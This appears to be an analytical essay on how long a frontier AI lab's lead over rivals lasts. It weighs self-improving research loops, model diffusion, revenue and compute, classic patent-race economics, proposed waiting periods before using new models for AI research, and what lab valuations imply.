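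The relevant quantity is therefore how much a lab gains from having better AI than its rival. A small experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured something close to this. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

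With Tadepalli's exponent, 1.8 times the research labour gives 1.4 times the progress. The leader and the second follower in the table differ by the same ratio, 14 to 10. An otherwise equal lab with tools four months behind might therefore settle about 4 points behind.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of *b*. Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are about 5.5 points apart on the ECI. If the lab with the older model gained 10 points a year from its own research, the lab with the newer model would gain almost 4 more, or about 0.7 for each point of lead. Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6% a month is about 1.3 a year, which is larger than 0.7, so on these figures the loop enlarges the gap but does not make it grow without limit. If the lab with the older model gained 18 points a year from its own research, about as much as the whole frontier has recently gained, *b* would also be about 1.3, and the loop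 and diffusion would balance.

This guess rests on one task in a pilot study, an assumed exponent and an unmeasured diffusion rate. It still shows that neither side of the argument can take the answer for granted. The task also had a clear measure of success, and AI probably helps less when researchers have to decide which question to study.

The loop could become stronger if AI replaces researchers instead of assisting them. In Tadepalli's model, a lab with ten times the compute and the same staff currently progresses 2.8 times as fast. The lab would progress ten times as fast if it could also use compute to supply the research labour, by running more copies of an AI researcher. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR (2026) tested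 an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

### Renting the leader's model

Parker Whitfill, an economist, has objected that a self-improvement loop may not protect the lab that started it. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, uses it to train GPT-7, and uses that to train GPT-8. A rival that gets access to GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9. The rival would then be ahead and would have spent far less, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

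Here the rival uses the model as a research assistant, much as Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude, rather than distilling it. In spring 2026, engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

The usual reply is that the leader can keep GPT-8 to itself. It could use its best model only internally and sell a weaker one, or sell narrow products of little use for AI research. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, which would matter if automated research needs a huge number of queries. Anthropic has done several of these things. When it first had Mythos, only its own engineers and some outsiders working on cybersecurity could use the model fully.

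Withholding a model protects the leader's advantage only while the model's parameters stay secret. A rival that stole them could run as many copies as its chips allowed, without going through the leader's accounts or safeguards. If another lab releases an equally good model, followers can rent that one, and the leader has given up sales without protecting its advantage.

In the extended gap equation, releasing a model removes the part of *b* that comes from using it. The rest of *b* depends on the difference between the leader's best internal model and the best model its rival can use, whether the rival built that model or pays for access. In November, Anthropic's best internal model was about 7 points ahead of its best released one on the company's own index. That was a real advantage over rivals that depended on public models, but it may have been a small one over OpenAI, which also had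 unreleased models.

A leader that withholds its best model also loses sales that could pay for more chips. Selling an older model might limit that loss for a while, but only if it is still better than what rivals offer.

### Revenue that buys compute

A better model attracts customers, whose payments buy chips that help the lab build the next model. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, writes that more revenue keeps this cycle going by paying for more compute. By Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

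Anthropic's November 2026 filing with the US securities regulator is the best public evidence of this loop. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose almost fivefold. In the first nine months of the year, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion from customers, which covered nearly all of its $34.5 billion in expenses. More than half of those expenses were for compute and infrastructure.

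*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic, which still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic could therefore buy compute much faster even if its sales stopped growing. Its success with customers had brought in revenue and had also attracted investors who expected it to win more customers.

But the same filing shows quarterly revenue growth slowing from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, Nolan reports, and rivals' lower prices may have been part of the reason. That is only about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, but a price war would pass more of the benefit of a better model to customers and leave less money for chips.

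Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $895 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, according to MarketWatch. At its latest quarterly rate, its revenue would total about $68 billion over a year. The company can draw on its reserves, so it is not close to running out of money. But its revenue must keep growing quickly for customers to keep paying for its expansion, and the company warns in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

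Revenue separates two labs only if the one that earns less cannot get money elsewhere. OpenAI took in much less than Anthropic in the third quarter but probably spent more, because investors covered the difference. Google and Meta can use their advertising profits. A lab with such funding can keep competing for years while the leader has more customers. The loop becomes much stronger if investors lose patience with the lab in second place.

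A lasting advantage in spending doesn't necessarily make the gap grow without limit. If one lab's compute grows fourfold a year and another's threefold, the ratio between their compute budgets keeps rising. But the ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each lab gains a steady number of points a year from its extra chips, and the first lab gains about 1.26 times as many as the second. Because this difference in speed is constant, the gap settles at a constant size as long as diffusion continues. It would keep growing only if the difference between the labs' compute growth rates kept widening, or if diffusion stopped.

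RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* reaches a similar result about which loop is stronger, based on 4,000 simulations of two competing economies under different assumptions. Between 40% and 60% of runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital could adjust, ended with the leader's income from AI at 100 times the follower's and the gap still widening. Self-improving AI contributed to this outcome in 96% of those runs. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs got there by accumulating chips and customers alone, almost all of them by reinvesting income in hardware. Learning from customers' use of the product was almost never enough by itself.

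Those percentages depend on the range of assumptions in the simulations, so they are not probabilities. They also concern income gaps between economies, which can widen even if the best models are equally good. The time scale is long by the standards of AI labs. The median run took about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap through self-improving AI and about 14.5 years through accumulation, though some runs took as little as three.

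A simpler loop may have mattered more so far. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were outperforming other labs before AI could do much AI research. Early success brought them investment, customers and talented staff, which produced further success. The essay predicts that at least one of the two will stay in front for the next few years. Either could still overtake the other, since both benefit from the same process.

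Anthropic seems to regard the research loop as essential to its business. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that the core of its plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic would have less reason to warn investors about this if it thought customers and capital would keep it ahead.

### Who tries harder

Whether a lead grows also depends on how much each lab chooses to invest. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, mostly with models of companies racing for a patent, and have found reasons for the leader to invest more and reasons to invest less.

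In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an incumbent has a stronger incentive than a challenger to patent a new product first. Suppose the incumbent earns $100 million a year as the only seller. If a challenger patents a rival product, the two compete and earn $40 million each. The challenger gains $40 million a year by getting the patent, but the incumbent avoids losing $60 million a year by getting it first. The incumbent will therefore outbid the challenger, and may do so even if it never plans to use the patent. The argument holds whenever the two companies would earn less in total by competing than the incumbent earns alone.

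Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends more is certain to win. Jennifer Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983), assumed that spending only raises the chance of an early discovery, and reached the opposite conclusion for major innovations. Suppose the incumbent earns $50 million a year from the old product, and whoever invents the new one will take the whole market and earn $100 million a year. Succeeding a year sooner would gain the challenger $100 million, because it was earning nothing before, but would gain the incumbent only $50 million, because the new product replaces sales it already had. The challenger therefore has more to gain from speeding up the discovery and spends more on it.

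Josh Lerner tested these ideas on disk drives in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997). From 1971 to 1988, manufacturers competed mainly to store more data in a given area, and the one with the highest density could take customers from the rest. Lerner found that companies trailing the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was, which fits Reinganum's theory. But trailing companies can also improve by copying what others have already done, so many of these advances may have helped them catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

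Both theories describe a race for a single invention. In a longer race, the size of the gap affects how hard each side tries. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Christopher Harris and John Vickers, 1987) models such a race. In the model, both competitors try hardest when they are level, and the leader tries harder than the follower. A follower that is far behind expects to lose, so it invests less, which makes losing more likely.

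### Which assumptions fit AI

Reinganum assumed that research is uncertain, which is true of AI. The case of Grok 4 suggests that even a huge training run does not guarantee the best model. Reinganum also assumed that the new product takes the old one's market, which fits AI fairly well, since many customers move to a better model within weeks.

The leader's reluctance to replace its own product is probably weaker in AI than in her model. An AI lab knows that a rival will soon make its current model obsolete, so it has little to gain by protecting that model's sales. It still has a related reason to hold back, because chips that are training the next model can't serve customers. In Gan's model, each lab divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. A lab with many paying customers gives up more revenue when it moves chips to research than a lab with few.

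Gilbert and Newbery's main mechanism, a patent that shuts the challenger out, hardly exists in AI. No lab has been able to stop its rivals from building reasoning models or coding agents. Their argument fits the market for scarce inputs better. When one lab reserves a chip or a power connection, the others can't use it, so a leader may contract for more capacity than it immediately needs, partly to keep it from rivals. Anthropic's commitments could have this effect, although the need to replace expensive short-term compute is enough to explain them.

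The labs' behaviour also fits the idea that close or wealthy followers try harder and distant ones give up. Meta responded to Llama 4's failure by spending billions of dollars on staff and data, whereas Adept and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. But greater effort speeds up a follower only if it can turn money into good research, which took Google and Meta more than a year. None of the three theories includes the possibility that the leader's product makes its next invention easier, which is the feedback loop that matters most to Anthropic.

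Finally, a lab's incentive to be first depends on what it wins by being first. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models labs competing for a commercial prize, with a parameter κ (kappa) for how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning. If κ is zero, the prize is a lottery in which hurrying gives a lab no advantage. If κ were 0.1 per month, a six-month head start would give one of two otherwise equal labs about a 65% chance of winning. Nobody has measured κ for AI, but customers have not been very loyal so far. In spring 2026, many insiders were moving back to OpenAI's tools, only months after they had largely agreed that Anthropic was ahead in coding.

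## What this means for competition between AI developers

Labs, investors and governments rarely know how much being first is worth, so they act on beliefs about how long a lead lasts. Fragile leads are a reason to race. If leads are secure, a leader may feel able to slow down, but a government may also loosen its safety rules now in the hope of gaining a lasting lead.

### If we slow down, will others pass us?

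In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the usual objection that slowing down would help China.

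That objection holds only if a follower can pass the leader through its own research, because copying can at best bring it level. In the invented example, the follower settled 4 points behind, with its own research adding 10 points a year and the leader's adding 14. If the leader slows permanently to 12 points a year, the gap settles at 2 points. The follower passes only if the leader drops below 10, a cut of more than 29%. A temporary halt does less lasting damage. The leader is still 1.9 points ahead after 60 days without progress and 0.9 points ahead after 90, and the gap grows back towards 4 once it returns to its old speed.

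The objection is stronger when labs are nearly level. Anthropic's five-point lead on the ECI in November lasted about eight days, so the company could have lost first place by pausing even briefly. But a lab that loses first place may still be close behind. At the frontier's recent pace of about 19 points a year, two weeks of progress is about 0.7 points, too little to measure reliably on the index.

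The objection to a pause is strongest if being ahead makes the leader progress faster. In the invented example where each point of lead adds 1.2 points a year to the leader's speed, a leader with slightly slower research than its follower pulls away only if it is more than 5 points ahead. If a leader with a 6-point lead halted for about five weeks, it would return with a 4-point lead and never regain the lost ground. Rough estimates suggest that this effect is weaker than diffusion or about as strong, so the danger is possible but unproven.

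None of this applies to a slowdown that binds every lab equally, since it would not change their ranking. That may be why Amodei's rivals could endorse one so quickly.

### What a 60-to-90-day wait would cost

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation in November, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Under the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait for each of its own models that advances the frontier.

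Research continues during such a wait because researchers can still use the previous model. The delay to AI progress therefore depends on how much better the new model is as a research tool and how many times the wait recurs. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) using models from the AI Futures Project.

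| Wait before each new model helps with research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Both estimates come from the same group's models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

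A rougher calculation estimates how much progress a single lab would lose today. METR's experiment, combined with Tadepalli's formula, implied that tools four months newer give about 1.4 times the progress, so tools two months newer would give about 1.2 times. A lab that spent 14 days with tools two months out of date would lose about two days of progress per model. A lab that always worked with such tools, as it might under a 60-day rule, would lose about 15% of its speed. In the invented example, that would slow the leader from 14 points a year to about 12, and the follower would still not pass it.

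If the law covered every American lab, the rivals that mattered would be Chinese. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so a delay of about four months would use up more than half of that lead but not all of it. More of the lead would remain if catching up takes longer than the lag, as in Gan's example, where a follower six months behind needs twelve. None would remain on the shortest recent measurement, which put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the public frontier. That measurement excludes unreleased models, which probably make the true American lead longer. On balance, the United States as a whole seems able to wait the proposed time and stay ahead, but an agency that increased the wait "substantially", as Amodei's text allows, could soon use up the rest of the lead.

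### Can the leader afford caution?

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers worries about China partly by saying that "we" have a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Whether that is true depends on who "we" are, because the United States leads China by several months, while Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is sometimes a week and sometimes nonexistent. A lab that waits alone risks losing its own small lead, which it could avoid if a law made its American competitors wait too. This gives a cautious lab a good reason to support legislation, and it may help to explain why Anthropic set itself a 14-day wait when it had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

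Whether the lead is long enough also depends on how much caution is needed. As Gould and Bostock point out, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's follower needs only a year to catch a leader that has stopped completely. So the American lead may cover the wait Amodei proposes, but probably not the delay he says would help most. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any estimate of the lead.

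Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, American labs would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This would require measuring the lead well, which is hard because some models are unreleased and benchmarks are noisy. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Salib (2026) adds in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

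Critics on the other side think the 14-day wait is far too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would go through six more generations of Claude before reaching a critical level. The waits would then total at most 12 weeks, and less in practice because research would continue during them.

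Amodei also gives a safety reason for staying in front. He argues that a lab with good safety practices can pressure others to adopt them, and that this works best from first place. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and diffusion makes that drawback larger. He notes that a lab can still exert some of this pressure from second place.

### Loosening the rules to protect a national lead

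Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the view that a country should put off safety rules until it has an unassailable lead in AI the "Regulation Sacrifice." Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by being first exceeds the danger created by hurrying.

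Abiri disputes the first premise on the grounds that the American lead shrank despite far greater computing power and investment. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet on the site now called LMArena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap also narrowed on two benchmarks, from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH. Abiri attributes this to cheaper training, open publication, leaks and the movement of researchers between countries, and argues that export controls on chips pushed Chinese developers to use their hardware more efficiently.

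These numbers overstate the convergence. MMLU and MATH have a maximum score, so gaps on them can shrink while the follower stays just as many months behind. The LMArena figures also stop a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, one of the Chinese models that have come closest to the frontier. On the ECI, later Chinese open-weight models had longer lags, and no Chinese model has yet taken the lead. Abiri shows that the American lead is short, but the United States will not necessarily lose it, because American labs have kept renewing it.

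The plan to win first and regulate later requires a time when the leader can safely stop to write the rules. If the leader has to keep renewing its lead because rivals are always a few months behind, that time never comes, and the argument for postponing the rules is as strong next year as it is now. Loosening rules also helps a country less when its rival does the same. Abiri describes how China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI. If two governments speed up their labs by the same proportion, the follower stays the same number of months behind and both countries have fewer safeguards.

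Some recent evidence also bears on the second premise. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. Good security makes it harder for a rival to steal a model, so such a precaution may protect a lead better than moving a few days faster would.

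The best reply to Abiri is that even a lead of months may matter if it comes when AI is advancing very quickly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) responds to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In Gan's model, the capability gap between a leading lab and one that stays six months behind is about seven times as large at the end of an 18-month takeoff as in month 6. A country six months ahead at that point might be able to secure its infrastructure, or disable a rival's, before the rival had comparable AI.

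Abiri concedes part of this, writing that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. But such benefits are doubtful. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

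The reply shows that a short lead may still matter, but it supports guarding the lead more than abandoning safety rules. Halving the rate of diffusion would gain the leader almost three months in Gan's model, about as long as the wait Amodei proposes. A government could try to slow diffusion by improving security at the labs, and most safety rules would help with that. If a few months of rapid progress would decide so much, mistakes made during them would also be unusually harmful.

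### Technical leads and commercial leads

A lab can have the best model without having the most customers. Most businesses use a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their software send text to the model and receive an answer. Switching models can be as simple as changing a setting, and services such as OpenRouter offer models from many labs through one connection. A customer can also use several suppliers at once, sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to the best.

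Nicolas gives OpenRouter's average prices for October 2026 as $0.52 per million tokens for closed models and $0.084 for open ones. At those prices, a customer that sends 100 million tokens a month to closed models pays $52. If it moves the easiest 70 million to open models, it pays about $21. The closed lab keeps its technical lead and still does this customer's hardest work, but it loses 70% of its revenue from the customer.

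Many customers on OpenRouter seem to have done something like this. Open models' share of tokens there rose from 32% in January to 70% in October. But OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch easily, so its data is weak evidence about large companies. To change supplier, a large company may have to do a new security review, sign a new contract, and retest every task on a model that behaves differently. Nicolas reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier.

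These frictions let a lab keep its revenue after losing the top score. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI for most of September, yet Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was about $17 billion, compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on API access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share. Anthropic's strength in software engineering probably helped. In June, the US government had Anthropic's best models taken off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh, and the company's revenue still grew by 47% in the following quarter.

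A developer can also reach or approach the top of a capability index without leading the market. Google took the top of the ECI in November 2025, but Pejic says it appears to be a distant third in companies' API spending. Google sells much of its AI bundled with its office software and cloud services, and API spending doesn't include those sales. Meta came close to the top of one index in October 2026 and still has little weight in the market. OpenAI remains dominant among consumers, though Pejic says its advantage there is shrinking quickly.

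### What the valuations presuppose

Pejic reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had expected. OpenAI is still private, and its latest target valuation was $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's valuation was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI's target is about 31 times.

Suppose that investors who buy at such prices want a return of 10% a year for five years, without dividends or new shares. Anthropic would then have to be worth about $2.4 trillion at the end of that period. If it were by then a mature company that kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors paid 25 times that profit, it would need revenue of nearly $390 billion a year. That is almost six times its current rate and would require growth of about 42% every year. OpenAI would need about $320 billion, or eight times its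 current rate. Different assumptions would change these figures a lot, but modest growth would not be enough under any reasonable ones.

Each company could reach such figures without always holding the top score, but it would have to keep charging well above its costs, including the cost of developing new models. The valuations are consistent with investors expecting either one winner or several. Investors might expect both labs to be worth over a trillion dollars, or they might expect only one to succeed and be worth $2.75 trillion, with the odds about 55 to 45 in Anthropic's favour.

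Pejic thinks the race is now between Anthropic and Google, because public investors can fund Anthropic while OpenAI would probably have to accept a lower price than its target. This judgement is about funding rather than model quality, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's best model on the ECI. But OpenAI's models could fall behind if the company had to cut its spending on compute.

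Investors also limit how cautious a lab can be, though perhaps less than people assume. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the 14-day wait. On the day of the announcement, they were up about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times. Pejic credits the wider recovery to Anthropic's inclusion in a major share index and to news of its research on encryption. The rise therefore does not show that investors liked the wait, but they evidently did not see it as a serious threat to the company.

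### A commodity, or a race to produce the next model

Some critics of these valuations think that AI models are becoming commodities, interchangeable goods whose price competition drives down to the cost of production. This is a commercial version of the "no moat" memo's argument, and Nicolas accepts much of it. The price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, which means it falls by more than half in the four months that open models take to catch up, so a lab that stopped developing new models would soon have little to sell.

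Nicolas replies that staying ahead is what counts, because customers pay extra for whichever model is currently best. Anthropic and OpenAI release models about every eight weeks, roughly twice as fast as open models catch up. As evidence, Nicolas notes that closed models on OpenRouter cost 4.3 times as much as open ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October.

That ratio makes closed labs' position look stronger than it was. Both prices fell, and the difference between them shrank from $0.93 to $0.44 per million tokens. Combined with the token shares, these prices imply that closed models' share of spending on OpenRouter fell from about 90% to 72%. Closed labs may still have earned more than before, since the market was growing quickly.

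In both views, each model is an asset that soon loses its value. They differ over whether a lab can earn enough from one model to pay for the next before rivals catch up. Anthropic nearly did so in the first nine months of 2026, when its revenue covered almost all of its expenses. By one reading of its accounts, serving customers cost only about 15% of revenue, or about 35% including payments to cloud partners and the cost of free users. Most of the rest went to developing new models. OpenAI's operating costs were more than twice its revenue in the third quarter, so it still needs investors to pay for its next model.

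As Nicolas also points out, companies have built huge businesses on email and other free standards, but they did not usually earn their money from the standard itself. If models became interchangeable, much of the profit could go to firms that build products on them, and the labs would share in it only by selling such products themselves.

The more customers use AI for long research or engineering projects, and not just simple jobs that a cheap model already does well, the more a lab can earn from a technical lead of only a few months.
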